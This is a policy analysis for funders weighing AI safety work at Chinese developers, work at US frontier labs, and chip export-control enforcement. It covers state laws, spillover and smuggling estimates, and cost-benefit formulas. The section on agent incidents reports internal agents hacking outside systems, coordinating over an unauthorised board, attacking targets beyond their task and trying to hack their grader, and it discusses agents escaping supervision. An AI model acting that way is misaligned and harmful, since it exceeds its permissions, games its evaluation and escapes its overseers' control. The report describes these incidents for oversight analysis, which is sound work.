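Funders' announcements give a rough idea of how much money is already available for this work. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on one call for technical safety research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money, announced about $34 million in grants that year, most of it related to AI. UK AISI launched its Alignment Project with £15 million (about $20 million). METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings large donors together.

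That adds up to about $110 million. The announcements cover different periods and are one to two years old, so the figure is a minimum for recent giving, not a total for 2026. It also excludes the leaders' spending on their own safety teams, which is probably larger. For comparison, the organiser of the International Dialogues on AI Safety has received about $1.6 million. Another $1 million would add about 1 per cent to the $110 million and more than 60 per cent to the organiser's funding.

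Those percentages would favour China if the two fields had equally good projects waiting, but some work on the frontier leaders is new and has hardly any money or people yet. For example, Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and few people outside the companies know how to do one. Training auditors during 2027 is a much less crowded option than funding another paper on how to monitor a model.

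### What the agent incidents show

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked into other organisations' systems. The worst case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack over several days. Amodei adds that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program grading them.

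The incident suggests that loss of control is already a problem at the frontier leaders. METR had concluded only that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. In this incident, agents organised themselves without permission, though they did little damage. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His timeline is weaker evidence than the incident, because he is arguing for a policy and his essay gives no calculation to support it.

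The Center for American Progress reports that both companies responded by pausing training on new models, then largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. They might have done that without outside pressure, because a company doesn't want its agents breaking into other people's systems. But outsiders did find out what had happened, and two METR employees and a contractor could examine how the agents had behaved. If the same thing had happened inside a Chinese developer, the public would probably not have heard of it.

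### How far laws and staff can bind the leaders

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under California's law, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires those reports within 72 hours. The Illinois law takes effect at the same time, and its audit requirement starts a year later.

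These laws show that outsiders can win binding rules within a year or two, which nobody has managed in China. They change less than one might hope because the leaders had already published frameworks. A company in California can still weaken its framework. The main gain is that it must now publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law's effect will also depend on how officials apply it, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. A few experts advising a state agency could therefore have an unusually large effect.

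Federal law has been much harder to change. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and White House officials increasingly regard AI leaders as a political liability. Congress could also cancel the state laws and put little in their place. A funder who puts the chance of that at one in four should cut the expected value of state work by about a quarter.

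Employees have less protection than the public attention to Coxon might suggest. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" over sensitive information and denied that the firings concerned safety. The researchers dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR.

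Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the case exposes a gap in the law. California protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it, but talking to an outside evaluator may not be protected. An amendment covering approved evaluators would be easy to draft, and embedded evaluators will learn much less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

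### Whether good practice spreads to China

If Chinese developers copy the leaders, money spent on the leaders also improves practice in China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks practices spread through a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes a safety method and others adopt it. Anthropic also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

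The recruiting effect on Chinese developers must be weak, since few engineers choose between Anthropic and DeepSeek. ByteDance's safety jobs in San Jose are an exception. Publication works better because anyone can read a paper. The table compares some early examples at American companies with similar steps Chinese developers took later.

| Practice | American example | Chinese example | Gap in months |
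|---|---|---|---|
| System card with outside tests of severe risks | OpenAI, GPT-4, March 2023 | Tencent, Hy4, November 2026 | 44 |
| Team for severe risks called "preparedness" | OpenAI, October 2023 | ByteDance's Seed, October 2026 | 36 |
| Published frontier safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | None at the three companies in the safety index by June 2026 | More than 33 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from training data | OpenAI, gpt-oss, August 2025 | Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 14 |
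| Limiting a release because of hacking ability | Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Z.ai, GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4 |

The older practices took about three years or more to appear, while the two newest took 14 months and four months. These gaps don't prove that any developer copied another. Z.ai's gap is about as long as the capability lag, as one would expect if developers take a precaution only when their own models become dangerous enough to need it.

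If a Chinese developer is four to nine months behind the frontier and copies a precaution after 36 months, it goes without that precaution for 27 to 32 months, which is longer than many defences take to build. A funder who counts on spillover should therefore also pay to speed it up, for instance by translating a method into Chinese and publishing code that works on open-weight models. The Center for American Progress argues that American developers should publish their alignment and control research even if China publishes nothing in return, because Chinese developers might build it into models that people use around the world.

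An example shows what spillover might be worth. Suppose $1 million raises the chance that the leaders adopt some new practice by ten percentage points, and that each of five Chinese developers is 20 points more likely to adopt it if the leaders have. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 5, or a tenth of a changed practice in China, so each changed practice costs $10 million. That is twice the estimated cost of a well-designed dialogue aimed at one developer and a third of the cost of an ordinary dialogue, before counting any benefit at the leaders. If the leaders' adoption made each Chinese developer only five points more likely to follow, the cost per changed practice in China would be $40 million.

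Bad habits can also spread by copying, and the leaders' weakened promises to pause give Chinese companies a convenient precedent. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that even Anthropic's best practice is far from adequate, so successful copying might still leave everyone unsafe.

Work on American law could also help American negotiators with China. Around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV asked in a post why the United States wanted China to restrict dangerous models before it had investigated its own companies and subjected them to outside audits. The Illinois law and the investigations of OpenAI give the negotiators part of an answer. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, whom the think tank quotes, believes that honestly showing China what American companies observe and how they respond is a powerful way to influence China.

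### People who use open weights

Better safeguards on Anthropic's servers don't stop someone from misusing a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. On the threshold view, misuse of published Chinese weights accounts for 15 to 30 of the 100 points of risk, and most work on the frontier leaders doesn't reduce that risk.

Tighter rules for American companies could send more users to Chinese models. The Center for American Progress notes that the federal government exempts Chinese open-weight models from its secret rules for releasing models, while export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and makers of small models can't.

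The leaders can reduce some of this risk by letting software makers and hospitals use a new model before attackers have anything similar, which gives defenders a head start. Suppose this cuts the time needed to build a defence from 24 months to 21. If attackers get a similar model after six months, exposure falls from 18 months to 15, or by a sixth, regardless of who published the weights. Early access helps against flaws that somebody can patch, but much less in biology, where knowing about a danger earlier doesn't quickly produce a vaccine or a screening system.

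### The argument over pacing

Amodei's call to slow down is the proposal most likely to change the lead itself. His September essay set out three steps: embedded evaluators, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with governments such as China's. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest American laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

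The essay also called on Washington to keep advanced chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) lists the measures proposed: a ban on selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. The Chinese foreign ministry made its charge of "fearmongering" two days later. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, who also warned that "confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the state-run Global Times, which objected to "containment provisions targeting China".

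This looks more like a rejection of the terms than of all cooperation, since the two governments announced an incident channel less than two weeks later. Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety and to accept that it would stay behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't agree to any pacing deal that makes its second place permanent. That seems right, so evaluators and scientists who want to work with Chinese developers should avoid close association with Amodei's essay.

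Americans also had doubts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

Amodei went further in late November and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and pacing. The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic had already delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside the company, although OpenAI's leaders published their own call for shared limits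 the same day.

Whether slowing the leaders would let China take the lead depends on how long they wait and how much Chinese progress depends on theirs. Suppose the leaders produce two new generations a year and each wait delays them by its full length. They would lose four to six months a year, and a six-month lead would disappear in 12 to 18 months if China kept its pace. That is close to a worst case, because companies can keep using older models during the wait, and Chinese developers that learn from American models would slow down too.

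*America First*, an online essay, asks whether the United States could slow its AI development alone, since it needs an agreement only if China might otherwise overtake it. It could to some extent. On Epoch's index, Anthropic gains 18 to 25 points a year and Z.ai gains 16. At those rates, Anthropic could slow by between 11 and 36 per cent before Z.ai began to catch up. Doubling the time between models would be a much larger slowdown, and Washington would then need either an agreement with Beijing or another way to hold Chinese developers back.

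Most other work on the leaders doesn't raise this problem. An audit, an embedded team or legal advice for a worried employee might delay a company by days or weeks. A funder who is unsure about the lead can fund these and leave a general slowdown to governments, which would have to negotiate it anyway.

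## What compute controls offer instead

If the leading American developers slowed down much, the US government would need a way to slow Chinese developers too, and its main one is limiting their computing power. The limits work even on a company with no interest in safety, because a developer without enough chips cannot train a very dangerous model. But Chinese developers get around the limits on a large scale. People who defend the limits also often assume that an extra month of American lead makes the world correspondingly safer.

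### What the rules restrict

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules depend largely on a chip's *total processing performance* (TPP), roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to another country.

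Until January 2026, officials normally refused licences for the H200, which is older and weaker than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced this with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and require buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

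Few of the H200 chips approved for sale to China have arrived. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Reuters report from May that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or up to about 750,000 in total. But Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. According to Fudan University, Beijing objects to the US government taking a share of the revenue, and worries that someone could tamper with the chips while they pass through the United States for testing.

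The biggest recent change concerns rented computing power. Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent banned chips from a data centre abroad, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, counting linked data centres together. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

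The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think smugglers are especially likely to divert chips from those countries. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Officials will judge applications for data centres case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the department skipped the usual consultation but is accepting comments until 19 January, so the rule could still change.

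Limits on chipmaking equipment work more slowly but may last longer. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and people Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai thought a usable Chinese version was about five years away. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, is meant to align allied countries' limits on such equipment with American ones.

### How a shortage slows a developer

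A developer short of chips has to train smaller models or train for longer, and it can run fewer experiments to find out which ideas work. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that this handicap grows as AI agents take over more of the research, because a company with more chips can run more agents.

Chinese chips only partly fill the gap. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that engineers lose time adapting models to Huawei's. Huawei compensates by linking up to 8,192 chips into one system. This helps with training but does much less to lower the cost of answering each customer's request, which hurts companies that depend on foreign customers for growth. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's chips will provide about 4% as much total computing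 power as Nvidia's. They think export controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030.

### How computing power reaches China anyway

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, may have supplied both. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips, though it later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. In November the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List.

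Grunewald describes a more unusual route, citing Chinese financing documents in which Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner distributes drones, and its supplier was part of a business that sells alcohol online. Moonshot disputes the documents. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted chips using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records, and finds that some probably reach Chinese universities and others pass through Southeast Asia.

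Trade statistics give a rough idea of how much is smuggled. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds that the difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling. The difference could also come from servers made in Malaysia and resold legally through a third country, because China records where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they send them.

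Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, use prices to tell AI servers from ordinary ones. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. *No Red Flags* puts this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, with eight chips in each, that would be about 220,000 chips. The researchers also estimate that all the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. This larger figure depends on private data that their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check it. But even 220,000 chips would be several times the number of H200s that China has received legally.

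The November rule already seems to be having some effect. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and say banks have paused loans for related data centres. Supply was tightening before that. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota for Nvidia's overseas cloud partners and a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of its B300 chips. One remaining gap is that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

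Developers can also make do with fewer chips by training their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In a memorandum issued before the May summit, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of doing this on an industrial scale. Chip rules can't prevent it, so the American companies have to find and close the accounts that collect the answers.

### How large the gap in computing power is

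Parrack puts the American advantage at nine to one, while *America and China*, a Hoover Institution essay by Dan Wang, puts it at about seven to one. The numbers depend on guesses about smuggling and on whether a chip that Alibaba rents in Malaysia counts as Chinese.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies under two policies. In one, the US government lets Chinese companies rent chips through the big American cloud companies. In the other, it stops smuggling and offshore rental and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows the ratio of the US total to the Chinese companies' total under each policy.

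| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China makes many chips | 2030, if it makes few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 5 | 17 |

Strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap from six to 12. That fits Grunewald's estimate, since removing almost half of China's computing power would nearly double the ratio. But Rhodium Group thinks neither policy is the most likely outcome. It expects an inconsistent policy, with Washington worried about Chinese retaliation and influential people pressing the president for different things.

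### How many months the controls add

World AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). At that rate, an R-fold gap in computing power equals 12 × ln R / ln 3.3 months of growth, so a seven-fold gap is about 20 months.

Chinese models are only four to nine months behind in capability, so each month of computing lag has gone with roughly 0.2 to 0.45 months of capability lag. If strict enforcement doubled the computing gap, it would add seven months of computing lag and might add about 1.4 to 3.2 months of capability lag.

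The same method gives a rough estimate of the effect of the controls as a whole. American companies would have more chips even without the controls, because they have far more private investment. If the gap would then be threefold instead of sevenfold, the controls would account for 8.5 months of the computing lag, and so for about two to four months of the capability lag.

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They may be too high because the method assumes that losing some chips hurts a developer about as much as never having had them, whereas a company that loses a fifth of its chips can protect its flagship model and cut something else. They may be too low if Parrack is right that chips are becoming more important to research. The effect also takes time, because developers build new models with chips they obtained months earlier. It can't be measured from the capability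 figures alone, since Ahmed connects November's warning of a nine-month lag to a crackdown on distillation as well as to export controls.

Still, the controls almost certainly slow Chinese developers somewhat. Graylin, who is sceptical of tightening them further, thinks they are a real burden and that nobody at the frontier is getting round them without difficulty.

### Whether a slower follower is safer

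Suppose strict enforcement lengthens the lag from six months to eight. If a defence takes seven months to build, the controls remove the one month in which attackers could have used the ability before the defence was ready. If it takes 24 months, exposure falls from 18 months to 16, or by 11 per cent. Chip limits, like any other two-month delay, therefore help a little with the slow defences that worry people most in biology.

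The case for compute controls is stronger when the risk is a Chinese company losing control of its own AI. A developer with half as many chips can run about half as many agents at once, and any that escaped supervision would have less compute to use. A longer lag also makes a Chinese company less likely to be in the lead when the worst dangers arrive.

A shortage of chips might also increase one danger, because a company without enough chips to serve customers has an extra reason to publish its weights and let others run the model. Graylin thinks Chinese laboratories publish their weights more for commercial reasons than for political ones, which fits this explanation but also fits several others. If better access to chips led even one leading developer to keep its most dangerous model closed, the gain could be larger than the gain from a two-month delay. Nobody has shown that better access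 would have this effect, and Alibaba's decision to close some models and open others suggests that chip supply is only one factor.

### Whether the leaders use the time

The argument for controls often relies on American companies using the time from a longer lead to work on safety. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic argues for controls on the grounds that if the most powerful systems need speed limits, the United States can accept those limits only if something slows China too.

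So far, the leading developers have used little of their lead for safety, apart from some short delays to training. They were several months ahead when they weakened their promises to pause. If they used a tenth of an extra two months' lead for safety, that would add about six days of safety work.

A law could make the leading developers give up more of their lead. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between models would use up all the extra lead from strict enforcement in about one generation. Controls could therefore help offset the delay at the start of a slowdown, but any further delay would reduce the lead the developers already had.

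Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, not its few months' lead, and that pacing AI development may slow the country little or not at all overall. If so, Washington could require more caution now without waiting for tighter chip rules. The argument could fail if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs apart, or if export controls collapsed during the slowdown. Parrack considers both objections, and the second is a good reason to keep the present controls even if new ones add little.

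### Whether scarce chips mean less safety testing

Several people told Graylin in Shanghai that American restrictions can undermine safety, because labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. Some said that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let them have more chips.

This is believable for some kinds of work. If monitoring every AI agent adds 5 per cent to the computing power the agents use, a company that is turning customers away may switch the monitor off. Experiments on training safer models can also use a lot of chips. It is much harder to believe for ordinary dangerous-capability evaluations. At Z.ai's prices, ten long attempts at a simulated network attack cost at most $4,400, which a company that trains frontier models can afford.

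Companies' behavior does not support the complaint very well either. Moonshot has reportedly used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, yet testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. Z.ai is on the Entity List and trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's chips, but it delayed a release over hacking risks. Two companies are too few to prove much, but they do show that a developer with better chips doesn't necessarily take more care. Extra chips might go straight into training a stronger model.

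The November rule also leaves enough computing power for testing. A data centre can provide Chinese companies with up to about 760 H200s' worth of computing power without crossing the threshold, enough to run more than 75 copies of GLM-5.2 at once. If testers need more, officials could approve licences for computing power that a named institute uses only for safety work. An outsider could propose this before comments close on 19 January. Someone would have to check what the institute was running, but that is easier in a rented data centre than on chips in China.

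### Self-sufficiency and resentment

Critics also argue that controls push China to do without American technology. Chinese companies made more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in the country in 2025, according to Fudan University, and more domestic systems are coming. Once Chinese developers have adapted to these systems, Washington cannot undo the change by lifting the controls.

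The reply is that China was going to pursue self-reliance anyway. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, traces the policy to 2018, when American sanctions hit the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and Xi told scientists that China could not buy or beg for core technologies. The effort began under foreign pressure but has continued even when that pressure eased. When Washington offered H200s this year, China took about a twentieth of what the reported approvals allowed. Controls on equipment also slow the domestic production that controls on chips encourage. In Rhodium Group's scenarios with strict enforcement, the gap in 2030 is either five-fold or 17-fold, depending on that production.

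Resentment is a more immediate problem for anyone who wants to work with Chinese developers. Graylin heard more complaints about export controls and the Entity List than about tariffs, and the most common request was to be removed from American lists. People were willing to cooperate on safety but doubted that the United States would keep its side of an agreement.

Official talks have continued despite this, and the two presidents went ahead with their Shenzhen meeting days after the November rule came out. But a company or institute can withdraw from a technical exchange much more quietly, so the diplomatic record may understate the damage.

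The Entity List probably harms engagement more than the chip limits do. Z.ai could not freely buy advanced chips even if it came off the list, because the licence requirement covers every company headquartered in China. But delisting would make it easier for Americans to share ordinary unpublished advice with Z.ai. Washington would have to weigh that benefit against its security reasons for listing the company. For safety practice alone, a trial delisting looks like a better concession than a shipment of chips.

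### Trading chips for safety promises

Some people would go further and offer China looser chip controls in return for better safety practice. Sheehan rejects this because safety depends on a developer's lasting interest, which a concession cannot create. McGuire thinks Beijing would not negotiate in good faith. The bargain would also be uneven, because China would keep the chips even if it later broke its promise on safety.

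Defenders of a bargain reply that China has little reason to accept limits that only make its second place permanent. Graylin accepts the sceptics' view of China's motives but thinks an arrangement that requires little of Beijing can still leave the United States better off if it creates something outsiders can check. He suggests a conditional trial delisting, a shared vocabulary for incidents and tests that both countries recognise, which would be much smaller concessions than advanced chips.

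The test for sharing safety methods also applies to a bargain that loosens chip controls in exchange for safer practice. If looser controls speed up a developer by a months and the promised practice removes a fraction s of the monthly risk, the bargain helps only when the world's existing exposure lasts longer than a(1 − s)/s months. Rhodium Group's two policies differ by 1 to 5.5 months of capability lag in 2030. If the speed-up is three months and the new practice would remove a quarter of the risk, the threshold is nine months. If China has only an even chance of keeping its promise, the expected reduction falls to an eighth and the threshold rises to 21 months. With a lag of six months, a defence that takes 24 months leaves 18 months of exposure, so the bargain helps if China is certain to keep its promise but not if the chance is even.

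Renting computing power to Chinese developers in exchange for better safety practice would be a safer bargain than selling them chips, because an American cloud company could cut off a developer that skipped its tests. That threat would work only if the developer could not get the same chips elsewhere. Rhodium Group says closing the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental is necessary under either policy. It is even more necessary if Washington wants safety practice in return for access. Anyone who favours a bargain therefore has reason to support enforcement first.

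Washington and Beijing have kept AI safety separate from chip controls in their talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the September talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, although these were the issue Beijing had pressed most consistently to reopen. Washington announced the incident channel that same week, so a modest agreement on safety did not require a concession on chips. A request that is more demanding for Chinese developers, such as outside testing before every release, might require one.

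The United States has also loosened its control on the H200 chip without asking for anything on safety. Its conditions covered supply, inspection and who could use the chips, but not how buyers tested their own models. If Washington plans to allow more chip sales anyway, it would be worth requiring buyers to publish the results of their dangerous-capability tests. Chinese companies might refuse, as they have mostly refused H200s on the present terms, but Washington would lose little by offering.

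### Running controls and engagement together

The two approaches can run together, and the US government is already trying this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the AI talks with China. His dual role lets him avoid announcing a new restriction just before a safety meeting, but it also makes it tempting to trade restrictions for safety cooperation, or the reverse, when a tariff deal is at stake.

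Compute controls and safety work with Chinese developers compete most directly for officials' time and for the goodwill of Chinese partners. Washington can reduce the loss of goodwill by publishing clear rules on which safety exchanges are legal, and by explaining a listing well enough that researchers know what they may still do. It would also help to keep the people who run shared evaluations out of enforcement, since a Chinese institute will not open its laboratory to someone who may be looking for smuggled chips.

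A philanthropic funder faces less of a conflict, because it cannot impose controls and does not have to pay for them. It can support people who trace smuggled chips, as Kondi did with trade and company records. Two researchers would cost $400,000 a year at $200,000 each, and their findings could help an agency that has far more companies to watch than staff. But a funder known for this work will struggle to host Chinese developers at a dialogue, so it should probably choose one role and leave the other to someone else.

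A researcher faces the same problem more acutely. Someone who has testified to Congress in favour of tighter chip rules may never get a meeting at Moonshot, however good their safety method is. The 17 February deadline is worth planning around whatever a researcher thinks of the controls. If Chinese developers lose rented chips that month and their safety staff keep answering foreign colleagues' messages, then compute controls and safety work with Chinese developers are compatible in practice as well as in theory.

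## Comparing the options with numbers and revising the choice

A funder with $10 million could spend it on safety practice at Chinese developers, on safety practice at the frontier leaders, or on better enforcement of the chip rules. These have little in common, but the funder can ask of each how much it would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. For work on safety practice in either country, the estimate is:

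benefit = R × s × f × a − h

- R is the total chance of a catastrophe over the years the funder cares about, if everyone carries on as now.
- s is the risk share, which "How much catastrophic risk runs through Chinese developers" put at about 8 to 57 per cent for China.
- f is the fraction of that share that a realistic set of better practices would remove. It is well below 1, because no grant will make a company perfectly careful.
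- a is the adoption gain, or how much likelier the money makes those practices. "What Chinese developers do now and what has changed their practice" gives reasons to keep it low.
- h is any increase in the chance of a catastrophe that the work itself causes, for instance through the leaks and backlash described in "Sharing safety methods: leakage, precedent and law".

All the inputs below are illustrative. They were chosen to put the three options close together, so that it is easier to see what changes their order.

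### Three ways to spend $10 million

Suppose R is 10 per cent and, for Chinese practice, let s = 0.2, f = 0.15 and a = 0.02. Leaving harm aside for now, the benefit is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.02 = 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, or six chances in 100,000 of preventing a catastrophe.

For the leaders, let s be 0.7 and f again 0.15, but let a be only 0.005, because this work already has much more money. The benefit is 5.25 × 10⁻⁵. (The remaining tenth of the risk depends on other developers, such as Meta and Mistral.)

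The leaders' share of the risk is 3.5 times as large as the Chinese share. If f is the same for both, work in China is the better option only if it raises adoption more than 3.5 times as much as work at the leaders does. In this example it raises adoption four times as much, so the two results are close.

An adoption gain of 0.02 is consistent with the earlier estimate that a well-designed dialogue changes one practice at one developer for about $5 million. At that price, $10 million buys two changes. An f of 0.15 describes an improvement across all the Chinese developers. If that means ten practices at each of ten companies, or 100 changes of equal value, then two changes are 2 per cent of the total, or 0.02.

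The benefit depends heavily on the quality of the project. An ordinary dialogue, at $30 million per changed practice, would have an adoption gain of 0.0033 and a benefit of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. If a meeting gave five developers the same good odds, each change would cost $1 million and the benefit would be 30 × 10⁻⁵, but a funder would probably run out of such meetings well before spending $10 million.

Harm can easily reverse the order. Work in China is ahead of work on the leaders by only 0.75 × 10⁻⁵, so expected harm greater than that puts it behind. For example, if the work has a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong, perhaps because a shared method speeds up a careless developer, and that would raise the chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points, work on the leaders is the better choice. Nobody can measure a risk that small, but a funder can still screen projects and refuse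 the ones with an obvious route to harm. Work on the leaders can do harm too, and the comparison should take that into account.

Compute controls need a different formula because they work by delaying Chinese developers, whose practice may stay the same:

benefit = R × a × (0.2d + 0.7gu)

Let a = 0.02 be the chance that the $10 million causes strict enforcement that would not have happened otherwise, for example by paying people to trace smuggled chips. Let d = 0.10 be the fraction of Chinese-run risk that the delay removes. Let g = 0.05 be the fraction of leader-run risk that would disappear if the leaders spent their extra lead time on safety, and let u = 0.2 be the chance that they do so. The benefit is then 0.1 × 0.02 × (0.02 + 0.007), or 5.4 × 10⁻⁵.

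A two-month delay shortens the period of exposure by 11 per cent when a defence needs 24 months, and d is close to that value. The value of u is low because the leaders have so far used little of their lead for safety. About three quarters of the benefit therefore comes from the delay itself. Controls would beat both other options if u were above roughly 0.29, and the benefit would double to 11 × 10⁻⁵ if the leaders were certain to use the time well.

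### Changing the risk share

The table repeats the calculation with the risk shares that a supporter of each view might choose. Everything else stays the same, and the benefits are in units of 10⁻⁵.

| View | Chinese share | Leaders' share | Chinese practice | Leaders' practice | Compute controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.2 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 5.25 | 5.4 |
| Threshold view | 0.4 | 0.5 | 12 | 3.75 | 9 |
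| Leader-first view | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 2.7 |

Work in China is worth more than three times as much as work on the leaders on the threshold view, but less than a quarter as much on the leader-first view. If the two shares always add up to 0.9, work in China comes first when the Chinese share is above 0.18, and work on the leaders comes first when it is below. With these inputs, controls never come first if the work in China does no harm, but in the starting example a harm of 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ from that work would be enough to put them first.

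A share of 5 per cent is an extreme version of the leader-first view, since it falls below the earlier range of 8 to 26 per cent for that view. At 17 per cent, the middle of that range, work in China gives 5.1 and work on the leaders gives 5.5, nearly a tie.

Most funders will be unsure which view is right, so they can weight the last two rows by how likely they think each view is. Work in China then beats work on the leaders if they think the threshold view has more than about a 37 per cent chance of being right. The figure is below half because wrongly ignoring China loses more (8.25) than wrongly ignoring the leaders (4.9).

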